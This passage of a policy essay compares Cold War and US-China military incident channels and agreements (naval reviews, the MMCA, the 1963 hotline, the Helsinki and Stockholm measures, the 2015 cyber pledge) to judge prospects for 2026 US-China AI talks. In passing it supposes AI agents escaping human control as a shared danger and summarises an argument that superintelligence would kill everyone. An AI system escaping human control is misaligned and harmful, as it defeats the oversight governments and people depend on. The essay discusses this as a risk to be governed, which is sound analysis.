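Moscow did not apologize for Nicholson's death until 1988 (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*). The reviews had resumed by that year at the latest, because the two navies used one to discuss a Black Sea clash in which Soviet warships had deliberately bumped two American ships. Griffiths reports that the admirals discussed it openly and sent their governments recommendations that helped resolve the dispute.

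The reviews have also continued with Russia, though less regularly. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions gaps of several years, but the two navies still met after Russia annexed Crimea, in 2017 and again in July 2018, in Moscow (U.S. Navy).

### How much the agreement did

A memo saying that officials met every year does not show that the meetings had any effect. The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, but it had also fallen in late 1968 and 1969, before there was any agreement, so better relations or a change in Soviet orders could explain part of the later decline. Dangerous encounters also continued. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart (2018).

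Specific complaints provide better evidence. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He added that the US Navy had changed its own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers. Lehman had good reason to praise an agreement that his own service ran, but he would have been less likely to volunteer that the Americans had changed their conduct too if the reviews were an empty formality.

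### The agreement with China

In October 1994 a Chinese submarine tried to shadow the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Yellow Sea. A few months later Washington said it wanted an agreement with Beijing modeled on its incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow. The negotiations took nearly three years and produced the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed on 19 January 1998. According to Winkler, who advised the US delegation, the Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War.

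The MMCA borrowed the format of the naval reviews, with annual meetings, working groups of mid-ranking officers and private proceedings, but not the detailed rules of conduct. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted procedures to keep ships and aircraft from colliding, while the Chinese wanted a place to discuss larger political and military questions, including why American spy planes were flying near China at all.

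Sixteen months after the MMCA was signed, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing broke off military contacts. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The MMCA was supposed to prevent this kind of accident. Griffiths concludes that it seems to have helped neither to prevent the collision nor to resolve the dispute. Officials still held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September, while most other military contacts were frozen.

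The two governments later added some of the missing rules. A memorandum of November 2014 covered encounters between ships, and an annex of September 2015 covered aircraft. But in December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video meeting after a disagreement over the agenda. Officers from the two sides met a year later. In August 2022 Beijing canceled the next meeting, and they did not meet again until April 2024, in Honolulu.

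Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have solved the main problem. Beijing regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as hostile and illegal, and Chinese crews have sometimes deliberately created danger to discourage it. One Chinese officer told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. The Soviet navy had more to gain from safety because its own ships spied off American coasts and needed the same protection. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a Soviet-style agreement with China, also stresses that the Soviet fleet operated around the world.

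A collision would hurt both countries, yet one government may want the other to keep worrying about it. This is a serious problem for the claim that common dangers keep talks going. The claim fits AI agents that escape human control better, since it is hard to see what either government would gain from the other's fear of them. It fits computer intrusions less well. Each country's state hackers benefit when the other side can't tell an accident from an attack, so an agency that runs such operations might be happy for an incident channel to go unused.

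### What the two governments have cut off

The MMCA was only one of the channels that stopped. The table covers the main breaks since 1999.

| Trigger | Channel cut | Length of break | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Military contacts; talks on arms control and human rights | About eight months for military contacts | Defense talks in Washington in January 2000 |
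| April 2001: collision near Hainan | Most military contacts, with Washington doing much of the cutting | More than a year | In steps, with high-level defense talks in December 2002 |
| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Commanders' calls, defense policy talks and the MMCA; talks on climate, drugs, crime and migration | About three months for climate; 17 to 20 months for the defense and MMCA talks | After Biden and Xi met in Bali (climate) and at Woodside (military) |
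| February 2023: US shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Most remaining contacts between senior officials | A few months | Talks between the two leaders' top foreign-policy aides |
| July 2024: US arms sales to Taiwan | Nuclear arms control talks, after one round in November 2023 | Still suspended when Biden left office | Not resumed by then |

The climate talks are the hardest case to reconcile with the argument that technical channels can outlast diplomacy. Climate change is among the dangers the two countries most plainly share, and the talks had nothing to do with Taiwan or the military, but Beijing suspended them anyway. Both the climate talks and the military talks resumed after the two presidents met, so the technical channels followed the diplomacy they were supposed to outlast. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies, another contributor to the National Committee's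 collection, thinks this is normal. He writes that high-level contact between the two countries "grinds to a halt without the impetus of presidential diplomacy".

The nuclear case is less clear-cut. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after Beijing suspended the nuclear talks. The two governments could still agree on a nuclear issue, but only because the presidents handled it themselves.

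### Why Beijing suspends talks

American officials tend to see these channels as a safeguard they will need most when relations are worst, so canceling them in a crisis seems to them to defeat the purpose. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) recommends keeping and strengthening the military channels even though Beijing tends to cut them in a crisis.

Chinese officials more often treat dialogue as something the other side earns by behaving well. Withdrawing it lets them show anger without using force, although in 2022 Beijing also held its largest exercises yet around Taiwan. Military talks are a convenient target because the Americans want them more, so Beijing loses less by canceling them and can ask for something before it returns. Redden and Saunders add that Chinese leaders regard the risk of an incident turning into a wider conflict as limited and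 manageable. If they are right, talks meant to reduce that risk have little value. The defense minister who left Austin's call unanswered in February 2023 may have held the same view.

The same logic weakens the claim that technical talks survive because they demand little of governments. A government loses little by cancelling a meeting that is easy to attend and that nobody at home would miss, so such a meeting is among the first it would consider cancelling in protest.

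American officials have also been tempted to use meetings to punish the other side. The Pentagon considered postponing the naval review in 1980, Weinberger used it to make a point in 1985, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken put off a trip to Beijing over the balloon. In the Soviet case, Washington was mostly the one tempted to punish, while Moscow valued the meeting. Chinese diplomatic tradition therefore can't be the only reason Washington and Beijing differ today, and much depends on which side needs the talks.

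Attending also carries political risk in Washington. Semafor asked senators about the planned AI talks after the May summit. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property. His objection would be harder to answer in the week after a crisis over Taiwan.

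### The unofficial talks

Unofficial talks have a much better record. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI has met about once every six months since 2019, through the pandemic, two changes of president and the worst period in the table. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, has counted twelve unofficial dialogues on AI. This suggests that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks are not a lone exception, though the count gives little indication of how many dialogues met during a crisis.

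Unofficial talks survive partly because neither government is formally taking part, so neither has to explain why it is meeting a rival. Chinese scholars still need their institutions' approval to attend, so when they came in years when relations were bad, someone in Beijing had presumably decided to let them. That fits the idea that Beijing wants to stay in touch and objects mainly to being seen doing so.

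Mazarr and colleagues propose using unofficial talks on Taiwan as a backchannel in case official communication fails. Unofficial talks on AI could similarly be used to explain a policy or ask what a statement meant. They would not work for an incident alert, because a professor in the talks can't confirm that a message comes from the US government and may not be reachable at night.

### What the survivors have in common

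The people who run the naval reviews and the Brookings-Tsinghua talks have a professional stake in them. Soviet admirals gained standing at home because the navy was the only service with its own channel to the Americans, and the US Navy defended the reviews against the secretary of defense. The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, which are unofficial, have spent years on them.

Winkler thinks the agreement succeeded partly because the navies raised complaints through attachés and kept the discussions private. He describes a Soviet frigate that pointed its gun at an American ammunition ship in about 1983. The Americans ignored it because they saw no reason why anyone would start a world war that way. He thinks that today a sailor would post a video and television presenters would demand a response.

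The agreement also required a review meeting every year, so anyone who wanted to skip one had to defend that decision, and in 1980 the lawyers made that hard. Without a fixed date, officials can let talks lapse without ever deciding to end them.

But the MMCA had most of these features too. Military officers ran it, the text called for annual meetings, and the proceedings were private. However, it was not equally useful to both sides. A second US-Soviet agreement also suggests that usefulness matters. In 1989 the two militaries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous activities near each other's forces and set up a joint commission to review the rules. The commission met in Florida in March 1990 and never again, because the Cold War ended and the troops it covered moved apart.

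| Talks | Who ran them | Meeting dates | Use to each side | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet naval reviews | The two navies | Every year, by agreement | High for both | One missed its date, in 1985 |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Unofficial experts | About twice a year | High for participants | Continued |
| MMCA | The two militaries | Every year, by agreement | Higher for the US | Stopped several times |
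| US-Soviet commission of 1989 | The two militaries | Review meetings | Fell away after 1990 | Met once |
| AI dialogue of 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng | Only the next exchange announced | Probably high for both on some risks | Not yet tested |

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these differ in many other ways. But the MMCA copied so much from the naval reviews that comparing the two is still useful. The comparison suggests that a good format protects talks only if both governments value them.

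### Whether 2026 is a test

The AI talks of 2026 developed while relations were relatively calm. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for the National Committee, described relations in May as a tactical truce that both presidents wanted. Trump had held back new export controls and delayed gestures of support for Taiwan. She warned that a détente led by two men could end "at a leader's whim". The September session took place during that truce, days before a summit, so it was only a weak test of whether the talks could survive a breakdown in relations.

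The official AI dialogue lapsed for 28 months after Geneva, even though neither country had broken off relations. Since the talks lapsed for lack of attention, they probably would not have survived a crisis.

The present dialogue has one advantage over the MMCA: Beijing has its own reasons to want warnings about American models. Otherwise it looks fragile. The two presidents announced it at a summit, so canceling it would be a visible protest. Neither government has published a schedule beyond the exchange due in November. The dialogue also depends on two officials who would be at the center of any economic fight.

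A proper test would be whether a working session goes ahead on schedule within a few weeks of a large arms sale to Taiwan or a new round of export controls. The expiry of the truce on 10 January could be a milder test.

Officials could improve the odds that talks survive by fixing two or three years of dates in writing before relations break down, as the US and Soviet navies did, and having a technical group meet on those dates whatever the ministers are doing. They could also agree now on a plain format for bad years, with a shorter meeting and no dinners or photographs. The Soviets tolerated such a format when the Americans imposed it in 1980, but withdrew in 1985 over a stricter version tied to a specific grievance. If both sides had agreed to the terms in advance, neither could easily take them as an insult.

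### Talks that change nothing

Skeptics argue that governments keep some talks going because the talks require nothing of them, and because continued meetings give whichever side is behind more time to catch up.

*Growing Tensions amid Dialogue*, a study of US-China meetings under Biden by the Israeli research institute INSS, found that the talks between National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi, which began after the balloon crisis, led to no substantive change in either country's policy. Both sides used the talks to steady relations and create an appearance of calm. Hsiao thinks the 2026 truce appeals to both governments because it gives them time to reduce their dependence on each other and find new ways to apply pressure.

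The naval agreement partly supports the skeptics. It lasted in part because the negotiators set aside the question of how far apart the two navies had to stay, and because it left both fleets free to keep growing and spying. A version that required either navy to keep its distance would probably have collapsed in the first year of bad relations. Still, the agreement led Soviet crews to stop certain kinds of harassment and American pilots to change how they approached Soviet bombers. Winkler was a lieutenant on a ship near Vladivostok during large American exercises there in 1984, in one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and saw both sides use the agreed signals to tell each other what they were about to do.

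Talks cause delay only if at least one side holds back while they go on. Neither navy postponed a ship because of the reviews, so neither lost time. AI talks would not cause delay either if both countries kept building models and improving their own safeguards. They would if Washington put off export controls, or Beijing put off rules for its own laboratories, to protect the next meeting. Congress could watch for delays in export controls fairly easily, but delays in Beijing's rules would be harder to see from outside.

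At his press conference, Lehman could name a practice the Soviets had dropped and one his own navy had changed. If the AI talks are doing anything else, Bessent or his successor should be able to do the same after a year or two of meetings, perhaps by pointing to a test that an American laboratory added because of something a Chinese engineer said.

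## When talks lead to formal agreements

Lehman could name those changes partly because the two navies had signed a text they could hold each other to. Bessent and He Lifeng have no such text. Each government published a few sentences on AI in its own account of the September summit, and in November Bessent described on television an understanding about military decisions. These are among the least formal commitments two governments can make, and the most formal is a treaty.

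### The ladder of formality

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) classifies US commitments to other countries by whether they are binding under international law and who must approve them. The table adds the looser forms of commitment that the United States and China mostly use.

| Form | What it is | Binding? | Approval in the US | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Each government publishes its own account | No | None | The AI passages of September 2026 |
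| Joint statement | One text that both publish | Usually not | None | The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 |
| Memorandum of understanding | A detailed text, often signed by ministries | Depends on wording and intent | Depends on whether it binds | The 1963 hotline; the 2014 military memoranda |
| Executive agreement | A binding agreement that skips the Senate's treaty vote | Yes | A basis in the Constitution, a statute or an earlier treaty | The 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles |
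| Treaty | A binding agreement that the president ratifies | Yes | Two thirds of the Senate | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses |

No court can make Beijing or Washington comply with an agreement, even a binding one. But breaking a binding agreement violates international law, which gives the other side a stronger complaint and gives lawyers in the government breaking it a reason to object. Non-binding texts can still carry moral and political weight.

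A memorandum of understanding can be binding or non-binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells negotiators who want a non-binding text to avoid "shall" and "agree" and to write "should" or "intend to". In the 1963 US-Soviet hotline memorandum, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the two governments "have agreed" to set up the link and "shall" keep it working. It entered into force the day they signed it, and the United States published it in its treaty series. By contrast, the memoranda that the US and Chinese defense ministries signed in 2014 are voluntary.

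American law also affects what the public learns. Since 2022 the State Department has had to send Congress both binding texts and the more important non-binding ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the law exempts non-binding texts made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The law also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but has no similar explicit rule for non-binding oral understandings. If a president reaches such an understanding with Xi in conversation, it is therefore unclear whether anyone has to record it.

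Limits on weapons are harder to agree on. A federal law, reproduced in govinfo's *Policy formulation*, bars the executive branch from committing the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has settled whether a cap on training AI models would count as limiting armaments, but a cap that covered military models probably would.

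### Why a rival would keep its word

A government has reason to keep a promise when breaking it would cost more than it brings. Let g be what the government would gain by cheating, p the chance that the other side finds out, and L what it would lose if that happened, including the benefits of the agreement. It should comply if

g < p × L.

If a country gains 10 by cheating and loses 20 if caught, the other side must detect more than half of all violations to deter it. If cheating brings nothing, detection hardly matters. Nobody can put real numbers on AI agreements, but the inequality shows why two conditions might make an agreement possible. A shared interest that needs no trust keeps the gain from cheating (g) low, and compliance that outsiders can observe raises the chance of detection (p). Either condition can partly make up for the lack of the other.

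The two sides must also be able to define what the agreement covers, because otherwise they can't tell whether anyone has broken it. Conditions within the governments matter too. Leaders can overrule agencies that would rather keep their freedom of action. An agency responsible for the agreement provides staff, holds meetings and answers complaints. A frightening event can persuade leaders that having no agreement is more dangerous than they had thought.

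### Agreements that hardly need checking

The US-Soviet hotline fits these conditions best. The idea had come up as early as 1958 without success, according to Miller (2024). Washington proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962 at the Geneva disarmament conference, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed on 20 June. Miller (2020) calls the hotline the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control.

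Neither side could gain much by cheating, because a government that let its end of the line fail would only lose its own means of explaining itself. The negotiators chose commercially available coding machines so that neither side had to show the other its secret ciphers. Each government prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

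The memorandum's subject was easy to define because it was a piece of equipment, a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki with a backup radio link through Tangier. The memorandum did not list which events required a message. Washington's view, quoted in FAS's *Hotline*, was that the line should "as a general matter, be reserved for emergency use". In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to send what was effectively an incident notice, telling Moscow why American planes were flying toward the area.

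The Lima statement of November 2024, on human control of nuclear weapons, also needed little checking, but for a different reason. Although neither government could inspect the other's command system, it is hard to see what either would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Six months later Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together without working-level negotiations, and each government published the sentence in its own account of the meeting.

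The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI that might inform that decision, such as software that judges whether radar has picked up an attack. A president who had four minutes to act on a machine's false alarm would still count as being in control. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

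The statement also does not define control, mention conventional weapons or name anyone to develop the commitment further. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the principle as "untouched" since then. The commitment was easy to make because it demanded so little, which is also why it probably changed little in how either military works. It may be most useful as a starting point, since Chinese and American officers could discuss warning systems without first arguing about whether machines should launch missiles.

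### From exercise notices to inspections

The European talks that began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 show how a loose promise can become a demanding one. Thirty-five states signed the Final Act, which was not legally binding. They promised, among other things, to give at least 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. On Soviet territory, the promise applied only within 250 kilometers of the western borders. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary.

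A large exercise is hard to hide, but these gaps let a government divide it into smaller ones, or announce it and leave out what others wanted to know. In 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, Moscow announced a large exercise, Zapad, without giving its name or the number of troops. Western governments complained that this broke the Helsinki rules, which they could do only because Moscow had accepted those rules.

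Negotiators in Stockholm worked on stricter measures from January 1984 and finished in September 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Threshold for land exercises | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometers deep | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | Voluntary | Required for larger exercises |
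| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |

The Stockholm document was also only politically binding, so the states made their promises much stricter without making them more formal. Making it legally binding would have added less than the inspections did. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

Moscow had long regarded inspection as legalized spying, but its position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. In August 1986 he sent his military chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to accept inspections on Soviet soil. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 may have weakened Soviet habits of secrecy, but the negotiators had already been at work for more than two years. Experience with the Helsinki notices helped them see which loopholes to close, but it doesn't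 explain why Moscow agreed to close them.

### Two promises from Beijing

In June 2013 Xi Jinping proposed to Barack Obama that their militaries notify each other of major activities and agree on rules for encounters. That December a Chinese ship cut across the path of the American cruiser *Cowpens*, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within about 20 feet of an American patrol plane. The two governments announced memoranda on both proposals in November 2014.

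The memorandum on notification was weaker than its title suggested. Its first two annexes covered defense policy announcements, such as the publication of official papers, and the observation of military exercises. Washington also wanted advance notice of missile launches, but the two countries never completed that part. China had signed a launch-notice agreement with Russia in 2009, so it didn't object to such agreements in general, but it apparently didn't want one with the United States.

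The memorandum on encounters had a clear subject, and the officers who meet under the MMCA were the obvious people to oversee it. Crews film each other, so violations are easy to detect and p in the inequality was high. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to the fall of 2023, more than in the previous decade. L was small because Beijing wanted the American flights to stop, so it had little to lose if Washington complained about how Chinese pilots responded to them. American officials reported a sharp drop in intercepts after Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, which suggests that Chinese pilots had been following policy and that the policy could change quickly.

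The two militaries still use the text. They reviewed the past year's conduct under it in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

The cyber pledge of September 2015 required more of Beijing. Obama and Xi said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. Sixteen months earlier, the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese army officers with that kind of theft, and Beijing had withdrawn from a working group on cyber issues in protest. In August 2015, American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions. Shortly before his own state visit, Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, where Meng and American officials settled the wording.

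The pledge banned only some spying, and the banned kind was hard to distinguish from the rest. Washington did not ask China to stop spying for national security, because the United States does that too. The pledge therefore didn't cover the theft of some 21.5 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which Americans had discovered that year. A hacker who copies the plans of a jet engine makes the same intrusion whether the plans go to an air force or a manufacturer, and investigators may not learn for years who used them.

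The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it thought worked from China or for its interests. In June 2016 it reported that successful intrusions by these groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years, with the steepest drop in the summer before the pledge. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, and FireEye linked it to several causes, including the American charges and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. The pledge, or the sanctions threat behind it, could have sped up a change that was already under way.

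The improvement did not last. In November 2018 the US trade representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had continued and seemed to have become more frequent and sophisticated. The next month prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking at least 45 technology companies over more than a decade. American officials said the hacking violated the pledge, and Beijing denied the accusations. By then the ministerial dialogue meant to review complaints had lapsed after its last meeting in October 2017, and a wider trade war had used up many of the penalties Washington could threaten.

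### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the six cases against the conditions. The entries are judgments, and a historian of any one case might change several of them.

| | Hotline 1963 | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Memoranda 2014 | Cyber pledge 2015 | Lima 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest that needs no trust | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Object both can define | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | In outline |
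| Compliance visible, or no need to check | Little need | Partly visible | Visible | Visible for encounters | Partly, and late | Little need |
| Leaders' backing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency that owns the text | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Until 2017 | No |
| Frightening event | Cuba | No | Doubtful | Near misses | No, a sanctions threat | No |
| Record | Modernized three times | Mostly kept, with gaps | Kept | Uneven | Fewer thefts, then breach | Unknown |

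Leaders backed all six agreements in the table, but this is limited evidence that their support is necessary, because the table leaves out failed efforts, and leaders back many of those too. Comparing the 1963 hotline with the 1958 proposal is more useful. The equipment and the common interest were much the same, but the Cuban crisis had happened in between. This suggests that fear can prompt an agreement when the other conditions are already in place. Fear isn't essential, because the Helsinki and Lima agreements were reached without it, and the threat of sanctions had a similar effect in 2015.

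Securing a promise doesn't ensure that it will be kept. Beijing made the cyber pledge although it had much to gain by breaking it, and according to the United States, it broke the pledge once the pressure changed. The encounter rules worked poorly in the years when Beijing saw little benefit in following them, even though everyone could see what its pilots did. The hotline lasted, and it needed no inspectors. Being able to see whether the other side complies helps when that side has something to lose, as in Stockholm, but it can't replace an interest in the agreement.

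Whether an agreement is legally binding explains little about whether it works. The only binding text in the table is the hotline memorandum, which the two governments would have had reason to honor anyway. The Stockholm measures worked without being legally binding.

### Three candidates in late 2026

Negotiators could try to turn three current ideas into written agreements.

| | Humans in military decisions | Notification of AI incidents | Duties before release |
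|---|---|---|---|
| Interest that needs no trust | For starting a war; less so for fighting one | Yes, for accidents | Partly |
| Object both can define | Not yet | Yes, with a written threshold | Partly |
| Compliance visible, or no need to check | No | Partly | Rules visible, tests mostly not |
| Leaders' backing | Yes | Yes | Not for binding duties in the US |
| Agency that owns the text | None named | None named | Candidates in both countries |
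| Frightening event | No military one known | The break-ins of 2026 | The break-ins and Mythos |

**Humans in military decisions.** Reuters reported that Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". Each would be a different agreement. The broadest would require a human to approve every order from a program that reorders spare parts for an air base. The narrowest would cover only the start of a major operation, so a drone swarm could choose its own targets once someone had launched it.

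Neither government included the understanding in its written statements on the meeting. In its account, China mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not apply this to military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Because it is oral and non-binding, the American reporting law does not cover it.

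Both presidents may well have meant the commitment. But the treasury secretary, who announced it, doesn't command any troops, and officers can't follow a commitment that their own government hasn't put in writing. Outsiders couldn't check compliance either, since a software update can let a weapon that needed human approval act without it. Neither leader wants a machine to start a war, so both have a strong interest in preventing that. Their interest in restraint is weak in individual engagements, where the side with faster weapons may win.

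The narrowest version of the understanding would be the easiest for the two governments to write down, in one sentence that both publish. They could then ask their defense ministries to define "major operation" and "involved". That would give it roughly the same status as the Lima understanding has now. The United States already has written, non-binding commitments with other countries in this field, including a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", which the Congressional Research Service lists among the texts the State Department has reported.

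A protocol for notifying each other of incidents meets more of the conditions than the other two. Like the hotline, it doesn't require either side to give up a capability, and each side wants to hear about the other's accidents. It is harder to define than the hotline because officials have to agree on which events require a notice. They must also be willing to admit failures, which the hotline never required.

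The protocol most clearly lacks a body responsible for running it. Yang reports that, by several accounts, the channel is so far an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. The two men can handle an occasional alert, but they can't maintain a list of thresholds or review the previous month's notices.

The protocol is not yet late by the standard of the hotline agreement, which the Soviet Union and the United States signed 76 days after Moscow accepted the idea. By 5 December, 70 days had passed since Washington and Beijing announced the AI channel. The protocol would not need a US Senate vote, because its notices would not limit any weapons. A non-binding memorandum would be quicker still. But if the Pentagon signed it under its own authority, it could fall outside the reporting rule, so Congress might prefer the State Department to sign.

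The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September shows how a formal agreement can be delayed even when the leaders support it, its subject is clear and two agencies are responsible for it. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that the militaries' working group, led by a Pentagon director for China and a Chinese senior colonel, met in early November and discussed further channels and ways to communicate quickly. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, said that negotiators had hoped to finish before Shenzhen but that disagreements within the US administration were slowing them down. No signing is publicly known.

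**Duties on developers.** Abiri argues in his Caixin article that a notification mechanism works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the logical next subject is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He adds that an idea that has already become policy in the United States stands in the way. He presumably means the belief that any regulation helps China win.

Each country would gain from testing its own models even if the other did not, so each has some reason to test without trusting the other. But a company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't, and it will complain to its government. The two countries would also have to reconcile tests that share a name but measure different things, such as those for chemical weapons risks.

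An agreement's legal form matters more here than in any of the older cases. Mulligan notes that non-binding instruments do not change existing law. If Trump and Xi signed a non-binding statement that all frontier models must pass certain tests, an American company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. Trump's June order made evaluations voluntary, so compulsory ones would probably need an act of Congress. China already requires many developers to register and test their models, though its rules are partly about political content.

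The most likely result is therefore that each country adopts its own domestic rule, with no bilateral agreement on the duties themselves. Officials could publish a joint list of the dangers that each country's tests should cover and leave each government to enforce its own version. Foreigners could read the rules and see which models were released late, but they would still have trouble finding out what happened inside a laboratory.

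### How much to aim for

Sheehan would not make the talks depend on binding agreements. He regards them as a bonus, because he thinks each country should reduce the risks for its own sake. One advantage of his approach is that a failed negotiation need not delay anyone's safety work. Its weakness is that self-interest may not lead a government to reduce the risks enough. A laboratory can be careful enough to satisfy its own country and still put other countries at risk.

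Others would begin with confidence-building measures, which make conduct easier to interpret without limiting what either side can build. Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the September agreements are such measures. They include no verification or enforcement and don't change the balance of AI power, so she thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control. Europe's experience supports starting this way. Fifteen years after the Helsinki accords, participants in the Helsinki process signed a treaty that limited tanks and other heavy weapons, with inspectors who already had some practice.

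But Europe's slow progress also worries people who want more. Fifteen years is a very long time in AI, which improves much faster than tanks did. The 1990 treaty also resulted at least as much from Gorbachev and the collapse of Soviet power as from the earlier notices.

The most demanding position is that only verified limits are adequate to the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban on developing it, with monitors overseeing any group of chips that has more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. If they are right, a channel for reporting accidents is close to useless, because nobody would survive the most serious accident to report it.

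The inequality shows why their proposal would be difficult to enforce. A government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would see an enormous gain in cheating, so the other side would need a very high chance of catching it. Chips and data centers are large enough to count, which would make cheating easier to detect. But inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable sites in both countries, and US approval would probably require the votes of 67 senators or an act of Congress. A government that shared their view of the danger would see no gain in cheating. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as inspections, and technical talks are one place to try.

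Yang objects to the Cold War model for a different reason. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command, whereas anyone can download an open AI model. He points out that by September Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models. He would treat AI risk more like a pathogen, with early warning wherever it appears. Limiting the largest data centers would do little about models already in circulation, but it could affect which models companies train next.

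Kimmel observes that China avoids negotiating when it is behind, which is a problem for anyone who wants limits on AI soon. Beijing has refused, for example, to join nuclear arms control talks with Washington and Moscow while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. If Kimmel is right, China will talk about AI but put off any real constraint until it has caught up.

Bessent takes nearly the opposite view, that Beijing entered talks because the United States was ahead. The comprehensive nuclear test ban gives this view some support. China signed the treaty in 1996 after about 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. But China had rushed to complete a last series of tests before signing, so the example could also support Kimmel's view.

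The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bessent explains why China talks and Kimmel explains why it avoids limits. A country that is behind may want to talk so that it can learn from the leader and slow it down, but still refuse any deal that would preserve the gap. Beijing's response should therefore depend on the kind of limit. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead. An equal ceiling above both countries' current levels would let China catch up and then stop the United States from pulling ahead again, which would make it more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

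If Kimmel is right, a narrowing gap should make Beijing more willing to accept limits. It may also make Washington less willing, since the United States would be giving up what remained of its lead. An incident protocol avoids this problem because it is equally useful to the country that is ahead and the one that is behind. Sheehan and Lonergan could both support one. So could advocates of a ban, though they would want both governments to go further.
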